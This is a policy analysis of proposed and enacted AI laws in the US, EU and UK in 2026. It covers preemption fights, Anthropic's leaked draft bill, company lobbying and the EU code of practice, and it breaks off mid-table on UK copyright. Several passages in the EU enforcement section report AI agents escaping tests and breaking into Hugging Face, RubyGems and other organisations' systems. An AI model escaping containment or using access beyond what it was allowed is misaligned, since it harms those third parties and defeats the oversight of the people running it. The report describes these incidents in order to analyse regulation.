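On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws governing how developers build AI while leaving states free to regulate how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have faced binding federal duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists a voluntary federal testing program and a duty to disclose AI-related mass layoffs.

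Few groups liked the exchange. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about dangerous AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing.

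The sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on children's safety, consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and their own purchases of AI. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive evaluators' reports and sue over violations of the federal rules.

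The federal duties would be heavier than the state duties they replaced. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need a public safety plan and a yearly outside audit. Evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether safeguards were adequate at developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. Each day of a violation could cost such a developer up to $1 million, or $365 million over a year.

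The Commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, without warning if the danger is urgent enough. The developer must obey at once.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless a final order replaces it.
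4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on new findings.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in court, which can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Developers would also have benefited, because the emergency process would have been the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Export controls like those on Anthropic's models might then have been unenforceable, though the government could have argued that it imposed them for another reason.

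The preemption had no delayed starting date, but developers had a year to publish their safety plans, so states could have lost their laws before the federal duties began. AVERI, Brundage's audit organization, raised this problem in *What They're Saying*, a collection of comments on the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but supported the bill overall. Bullock, who had rejected the June draft partly because of its preemption, also supported the bill, calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

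Trahan's office quoted no AI developers among the bill's supporters. The bill offered one national standard for disclosure, audits and incident reports, so a company that wanted uniformity above all had a good reason to back it. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, also favored uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

OpenAI's June blueprint called for a federal check on frontier models, carried out by private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the check would mean little unless the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had enough staff to keep up with every release.

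The *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by then, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). FRONTIER had been public for almost three months, so readers can compare the two directly.

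| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Causes covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by an unsupervised model; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
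| Evaluators | Need a license and must show independence from the industry | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| How courts treat Commerce's judgment | Overturn it only if arbitrary or unlawful | Decide every question for themselves |
| Standards that Commerce can update | Minimum requirements for safety plans and evaluations | None for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
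| What states would lose | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same kinds of law, plus the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's draft would have let developers pay their evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. The Massachusetts proposal has a similar rule, and FRONTIER also lets developers pay for their yearly audit. The larger difference is that nobody would have checked the evaluators' competence under Anthropic's draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Bullock predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have had to tell Commerce within 72 hours, but a developer could have avoided hiring anyone likely to find one.

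The court procedure mattered even more. FRONTIER keeps the model off the market during the dispute, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave it on the market until a judge ruled. In the worked example, a mistaken 45-day order would cost the large firm about $245 million in sales. Failing to stop a real danger could cost more than $1 billion or kill many people. For a model that could cause $10 billion in damage, a 45-day block would be worthwhile if the chance of that damage exceeded about 2.5%. The threshold is probably lower, because customers would spend some of the lost $245 million on other companies' models.

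The draft directed the court to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the limits on states would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. Hashim agreed this was arguably true, though he praised the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

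Critics also objected to the threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties. It probably would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. But FRONTIER had the same threshold, so this objection is not a reason to think Anthropic's draft was the weaker bill.

### Anthropic's defense and Amodei's statement

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply. Cimino wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The draft preserved state laws on children and whistleblowers and the courts' existing rules on liability. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability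 to shut down a model.

Cimino argued that the government could abuse a power as large as blocking and that courts should apply a meaningful test, though not one so strict that the government could never use the power. He noted that the thresholds came from California law and said it was probably time to revisit them. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any AI bill that did not limit regulation by either the states or the federal government. Stanciuc reported the promised revision in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

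Mowshowitz disagreed, replying that ordinary workplace dangers allow time to weigh costs and benefits, but a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible. He wanted the government to block first and argue afterwards. He had also suggested that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than the government failing to enforce them against everyone.

That explanation is plausible after the June export controls, but it does not fit the draft perfectly. Cimino wrote that the draft left export controls and the government's other national security powers alone. The FRONTIER Act would have protected Anthropic better against another sudden restriction because it made its own process exclusive.

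A desire to head off stricter laws explains more of the draft. Anthropic had recently praised the Massachusetts proposal, which would let the attorney general set standards for evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would probably have displaced that proposal while setting no federal standards for evaluators. Federal rules could have become stricter only if Congress passed another law. A sincere company could still have written this draft if it thought Republicans would accept nothing stronger, but that seems an odd assumption given that three Republicans had already sponsored FRONTIER.

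On December 7 Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for text reflecting Anthropic's policy framework, and that he had not read the resulting draft. He admitted mistakes and said that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). In October the company's spokesperson had presented the same text as policies Congress should act on. Amodei's account makes the draft weak evidence of his own views, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic's Washington staff thought the company could accept.

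In his November essay, published between the leak and this statement, Amodei took a different approach. He wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the essay's proposals as a federal floor, which states could exceed, and reports that they include a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. The change could reflect conviction or the backlash in October. The election may also have mattered, because Democrats had just won Congress and a bill with broad preemption had become harder to pass.

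### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their executives also paid to influence who would write these laws. Leading the Future, which had more than $125 million, campaigned for a national framework to replace state rules. Meta separately committed $65 million to four committees for state politics by February 2026, with an early focus on Texas and Illinois, according to the *New York Times*. Anthropic gave much less, $20 million, to Public First Action. Spending continued after these figures appeared, so the final totals are probably higher.

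Early results were mixed. In Illinois's March primaries, Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina the same month, a committee linked to Public First Action spent about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who won by about one percentage point. The margin was so narrow that the money may have decided the race, but so could any other advantage of that size.

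These results are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because the advertisements were often about other issues. Leading the Future, for example, attacked Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, over work that his former employer, Palantir, did for the immigration authorities.

Such spending can still make sense financially. Suppose a strict law would cost each of five large developers $491 million a year for four years, or $9.8 billion in total. A $125 million campaign would pay for itself if it cut the chance of that law passing by 1.3 percentage points. Some of the donors are investors or executives rather than developers, but they own stakes in companies that would bear the cost.

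### Three bills in December 2026

In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. Three bills now meet at least the last demand, since none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

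| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Approval required before release | Yes |
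| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The government can cap the growth of models' abilities |
| Republican sponsor | None formally | None | Maloy |

Preemption helped make the July version of FRONTIER bipartisan. Obernolte is not formally on the revised bill, though Trahan has said they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor even though it lacks preemption, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The White House has moved faster by telling frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

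Hashim and colleagues list no company endorsements in their comparison, so the companies' likely positions have to be inferred from their earlier statements. Altman told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and the MONITOR Act would require such approval. Altman and Brockman have since called for standards that keep people in control of AI, but that general call does not commit OpenAI to any of the bills. Amodei's speed limit is closest to the SAFE AI Act, whose cap could in effect stop companies from fully automating AI research. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to Parekh, so a legal limit would mainly constrain competitors without one, unless it were stricter than Anthropic's.

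## The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets binding rules on AI for 27 countries and largely stops them from adding their own. Congress is still debating a law of this kind. American companies that want a single national standard in the United States already have a single standard in Europe, but several of them lobbied to weaken it, so they evidently wanted more than uniformity.

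### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Commission's 2021 proposal was mainly about how people use AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since December 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or robot-assisted surgery, are legal, but the maker has to manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Chatbots and image generators are subject to lighter rules, including the marking rules of Article 50, and most other systems are subject to none.

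National governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Since August 2025, every developer of a new general-purpose model has had to document it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes such a risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, though a developer can contest this.

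The Act's high-risk rules mostly bind firms that make or use finished products, such as banks, employers and makers of medical devices, while its rules for general-purpose models bind companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral.

Suppose a startup uses GPT-4 to build a tool that screens job applicants. A rule on uses requires the startup to show that the tool is accurate and fair, although it has never seen GPT-4's training data. If the rule is on models instead, OpenAI does part of that work once for all its customers. This gave model developers a reason to prefer rules on uses, and their customers a reason to prefer rules on models.

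### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper that TIME obtained and published the following June. Lawmakers were considering whether to class general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have subjected GPT-3 to the same requirements as a hiring tool. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even though customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment covering systems whose output people might mistake for human work, and suggested relying instead on the Act's rules for labelling AI-generated content.

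OpenAI was offering a duty that was cheap to meet in place of an expensive one, almost two years before it backed a labelling bill in California and opposed SB 1047. Google similarly argued, according to the Future of Life Institute, that classing general-purpose models as high-risk would stifle innovation and that the law should target the applications that others build on them.

Lawmakers dropped the idea of classing all general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI's paper is the type of evidence needed to show regulatory capture, because it connects a company to the change. But lawmakers also had a good reason to make the change, since someone who writes poems with GPT-3 doesn't create the risks that a hiring tool does.

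The companies also faced rules on models. ChatGPT was released two months after OpenAI sent its paper, and by June 2023 the Parliament wanted separate duties for all "foundation models", its term for models with many possible uses. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the separate category.

### France, Germany and Italy object

In November 2023, as negotiations neared their end, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules on foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and wanted the Act to regulate applications.

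Two young European companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, stood to benefit. Mistral had a former French digital minister, Cédric O, as an adviser, and Aleph Alpha was Germany's best-known developer of language models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in public, much as OpenAI had in private, that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models.

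| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of all foundation models | The same developers, under codes of conduct | Developers of all general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Serious risks | All developers must assess and reduce them, with independent experts involved | Developers publish a description of each model's abilities and limits | Only developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce them |
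| Penalties | Yes | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |

The cost of compliance is a weak explanation for Mistral's opposition. The Future Society estimated that the Parliament's requirements would cost the developer of a model at 10²⁴ operations about €824,000. Mistral raised €385 million that December, more than 460 times that amount. But the company had little revenue, and it could not know how regulators would interpret untested requirements.

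The compromise also helped Mistral in a way it had not requested. The Commission thought at the time that the 10²⁵ threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so the strictest duties fell on Mistral's American rivals. Mistral had argued against all binding rules on models, and France kept seeking concessions until governments approved the text in February 2024, which suggests that Mistral was not trying to raise its rivals' costs.

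It is also uncertain whether the two companies changed their governments' minds. France and Germany wanted a national champion in AI, and Italy joined them though it had no comparable company to protect.

### Who signed the code of practice

The Act sets out the duties for general-purpose models only in broad terms, so 13 independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

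Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that companies signing the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Signing offers less protection than following official technical standards would, because only those standards create a legal presumption that a company complies. The European Parliament Research Service notes that the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

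The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, so a company could accept one and refuse another, an option American bills do not offer. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, although both had been close to the resistance to binding rules less than two years earlier. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code.

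The companies gave different reasons:

- **OpenAI** announced its decision together with a program to expand its business with European governments. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* describes EU countries as among its top markets for subscribers.
- **Anthropic** said the code fitted its values of transparency, safety and accountability, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.
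- **Microsoft's** president, Brad Smith, said the company wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, in remarks that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules.
- **Google** signed with reservations. Google worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.
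- **Amazon** signed with little public comment.
- **xAI** said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).
- **Meta's** global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

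### What the split implies

Compliance costs cannot explain the refusals. The safety chapter requires the most work, yet it is the only one that xAI accepted. Meta rejected even the transparency chapter, which is largely a documentation form. The Future Society put the cost of testing and documenting the largest models at about €1.4 million, less than 0.001% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

Copyright better explains xAI's choice. Companies that sign the copyright chapter promise to respect websites' machine-readable instructions against copying, not to bypass paywalls, and to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works. These promises can shrink the supply of training data, and they give copyright owners a standard to cite in a dispute. Five months later, xAI sued California over the state's training data law.

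But OpenAI and Anthropic signed the copyright chapter while authors were suing both, and Google signed despite sharing some of xAI's complaints. These companies may have cared more about good relations with a regulator in a large market.

Open-weight release probably mattered to Meta. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their model poses a systemic risk, and Meta's largest Llama model had taken nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The safety chapter expects developers to keep watching for risks after release and to add safeguards when necessary. Meta could do little about copies on other people's computers, a problem it also had with SB 1047.

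This explanation is incomplete, because Mistral also releases open-weight models, yet it signed the code. Kaplan's main reasons did not include open models either. If Meta had objected only to the safety chapter, it could have signed the other two. Meta may have objected to the Act as a whole, or expected the Trump administration to take its side.

Meta refused one European code but signed another, the 2026 code on marking AI-generated content, which lets developers release model weights without supervising every copy. These decisions fit the prediction that large developers accept cheap, predictable rules more readily than open-ended ones.

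### The summary of training data

The Act itself requires the training-data summary, so companies cannot avoid it by refusing to sign the code. Open-weight developers must publish one as well. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs.

The Commission's template is more specific than California's "high-level summary". A developer must name its main public datasets and list the web domains it scraped most, normally the top 10% by amount of content. Small companies may list fewer. A newspaper could therefore learn that a developer had used its website, but the owner of a small blog probably could not.

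Competitors and copyright owners can therefore learn more from the European summary than from California's, so developers have a stronger reason to object to the European one. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that some developers had still not published summaries by September 2026 and that the Commission had asked them for more transparency. Missing summaries do not prove that developers are resisting the rule, because they may have until 2027 to comply for some of their models.

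### How the high-risk rules slipped

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In early July 2025, the chief executives of leading European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop", citing the Act's complexity and the harm to Europe's competitiveness, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Mistral and industrial companies such as Airbus joined the appeal. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws.

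The lack of technical standards gave the Commission an independent reason to change its mind. In 2023 it had asked two European standards bodies to translate the high-risk rules into detailed specifications by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Without the standards, a company making a hiring tool would have had to guess how much testing was enough. Companies employ many of the experts who draft the standards, but there is no public evidence that the companies deliberately slowed the work.

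The European Parliament announced its approval of the changes in June 2026 (*AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval on June 29, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
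| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |
| Commission enforcement against model developers | August 2, 2026 | No change |

Relative to their size, small makers of high-risk products gain the most from the delay. The Commission's 2021 study estimated the yearly cost of compliance at €29,277 per system, plus €71,400 to maintain a quality management system. Over 16 months, a firm with one such product avoids about €134,000, or 79% of the study's assumed development cost for that product. A firm with fifty products avoids about €2 million, or 24% of their assumed development cost. Firms that already do some of the required work save less.

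The delay did little for frontier developers, whose main duties stayed on schedule. It mostly helped other companies, including the developers' customers. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks using high-risk systems welcomed the extra time, although they still had to tell customers about chatbots from August 2026.

The changes disappointed critics who wanted lighter duties. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that they were more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time.

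The delay has one feature of corrosive capture, since companies publicly asked for a weaker timetable and received most of it. The missing standards are a strong alternative explanation. In October 2026 the standards bodies published a standard for quality management systems, one of the largest fixed costs, and they are still working on the rest. If the standards are ready well before the next deadline, in December 2027, and companies ask for another delay, their earlier absence was probably not the main reason for the first one.

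### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models and restrict their access to the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a firm with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53.

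The Commission has few staff to exercise these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how the company was strengthening its safety and security practices in line with the Act.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

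By then AI agents had escaped from tests at two signatories of the code. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had gained access to three outside organizations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. According to Soares, the Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers.

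Regnier told reporters on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

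On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Press reports have described the companies as under investigation since October, but the Commission had not announced formal proceedings by December 6.

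Signing the code has not kept the two companies out of trouble, and it may have given the Commission more to check. Both promised to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could examine whether the companies had kept those promises. He thought this might do more to prevent future incidents than restricting a model, since a company can switch to another.

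### Do models in testing fall outside the Act?

The strongest legal defense for OpenAI and Anthropic is that their agents escaped during research, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, whose duties depend on a company placing something on the market or putting it into service. On this view, a model that has never left the laboratory is not yet a product.

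The Commission says developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Other parts of the Act support this reading. For example, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen before training ends. That duty would make little sense if the Act applied only to released models.

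The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory to gather data. That definition poorly fits an unplanned escape in which an agent breaks into another company's computers. The Commission's case therefore probably depends on what the companies did beforehand. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

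If the exemption covers unreleased models, the safety duties that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted by signing in 2025 do not bind them at the stage when their newest models are least understood. If it does not, the duties could interrupt research as well as releases, and complying would cost the companies considerably more than it appeared to in 2025.

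## The United Kingdom

The UK has no law on frontier AI. Since 2023 its governments have asked developers to let state experts test their models, and a developer that refuses pays no fine. Companies' conduct in the UK therefore shows what they will do when nobody can force them, which makes the country a useful contrast with the EU.

### The promises at Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Beforehand it encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* argued that openness can increase public trust. At the summit, governments and companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The plan was not legally binding, and it left open how much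 access the testers would get and what would happen if they found a danger. The UK set up its testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), the same month.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made stronger commitments on paper. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that defined which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

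Three months after the Seoul summit, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, and Google and Meta lobbied against it, although the bill's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe resembles the promise companies made at Seoul. But at Seoul each company defined intolerable risk for itself, and no attorney general could sue it for defining that risk wrongly.

### What the testers received

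The institute had poor access to models at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given it anything like early access. Meta's Nick Clegg objected to making companies satisfy separate testers in every country. Anthropic's Jack Clark liked the idea of testing before release but found it very hard to carry out.

The situation improved later that year, when the British institute and its American counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. On July 8, 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI already had early access to recent core models from developers such as Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

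Companies have the same reasons to cooperate with the British testers as with the American ones. In the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan described the work as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before a system is widely used.

Critics have accused two companies of falling short of the Seoul promises. xAI had published only a draft framework by the February 2025 deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that its models go through rigorous checks, including by AISI.

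Outsiders can check whether a company published a document on time, but they cannot easily verify complaints about access because no public register lists which models the institute received, how long before release it got them, or what it requested and did not get. There is too little public information to rank the companies by how well they cooperated.

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the state and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

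### The bill that did not arrive

The Conservative government decided against a single AI law and instead gave existing regulators five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, to apply in their own sectors. Before the July 2024 election, a Commons committee asked the next government to decide as a priority whether the country needed AI legislation, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*.

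Labour won after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans, repeated the promise but did not name a bill. In its reply to the committee, the new government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on proposals. It also planned to give AISI a legal basis, partly to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers.

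Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. ControlAI also wanted an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards.

Neither the consultation nor a bill appeared in 2025. The *Guardian* reported in February that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and both explanations could be true.

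Because the government published no draft, companies had no text to support or oppose. Public statements on the bill by OpenAI, Google or techUK, the British technology industry's main trade association, are hard to find. In California, a company's position on each version of SB 1047 is on the public record. The lack of British statements could mean that companies had no objection, lobbied privately, or never expected the bill to pass.

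The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revived the question. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan had already told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and that by October ministers still disagreed about how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government that month proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

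On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law to slow frontier AI. He spoke after a week of warnings from the prime minister and the intelligence service MI6 (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Reynolds told the BBC that a law that made Britain lose access to the best models would be "counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

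There is no sign that developers withdrew from testing when a binding law became possible. Their cooperation grew after Labour first promised such a law, and the clearest complaints, from Clegg and Clark, came before that promise. But this is weak evidence on whether voluntary testing would lose support if it became binding, because the possible law was never specific. The clause on inspections would provide a better test.

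### Would developers leave?

Reynolds's argument depends on what a law would require. Suppose the UK supplies 4% of a developer's $20 billion in annual revenue, or $800 million. The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation of the largest models would cost €410,000, and no company would give up $800 million to avoid that cost.

If the UK alone required approval before release, by contrast, the 90-day delay that cost the large firm about $490 million in the earlier example would cost it only about $20 million. The developer would therefore release the model elsewhere first and make British customers wait.

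The warning is therefore a strong argument against a British approval system, but a weak one against compulsory access for testers that does not delay a model's release. Reynolds was answering calls to slow AI down, so his remarks do not rule out compulsory testing. They are relevant to another gap that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified, the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also acknowledged that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

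### The copyright consultation

Companies left a much better record on copyright, because the government asked them all the same questions. British law allows text and data mining (automated analysis that involves copying works) without the owner's permission only for non-commercial research. A consultation that ran from December 17, 2024 to February 25, 2025 offered four options:

- **Option 0** left the law as it was.
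- **Option 1** required a license in all cases.
- **Option 2** created a broad exception that would let developers train on works without permission.
- **Option 3** created an exception but let copyright owners opt out, and required developers to be more open about their training data.

The government preferred option 3. It also asked whether AI-generated content should carry a label. Most of the 11,520 responses it received came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many were based on template letters, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

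OpenAI and Google published their answers. Microsoft's position comes from evidence it gave to a House of Lords committee ten months later, in December 2025, so the company may have had time to adjust it. techUK's position comes from letters and articles.

| | Training on copyrighted works | Disclosure of training data | Labels on AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Option 2 | A general description, going no further than EU rules | A simple baseline requirement for images, audio and video, but not text |
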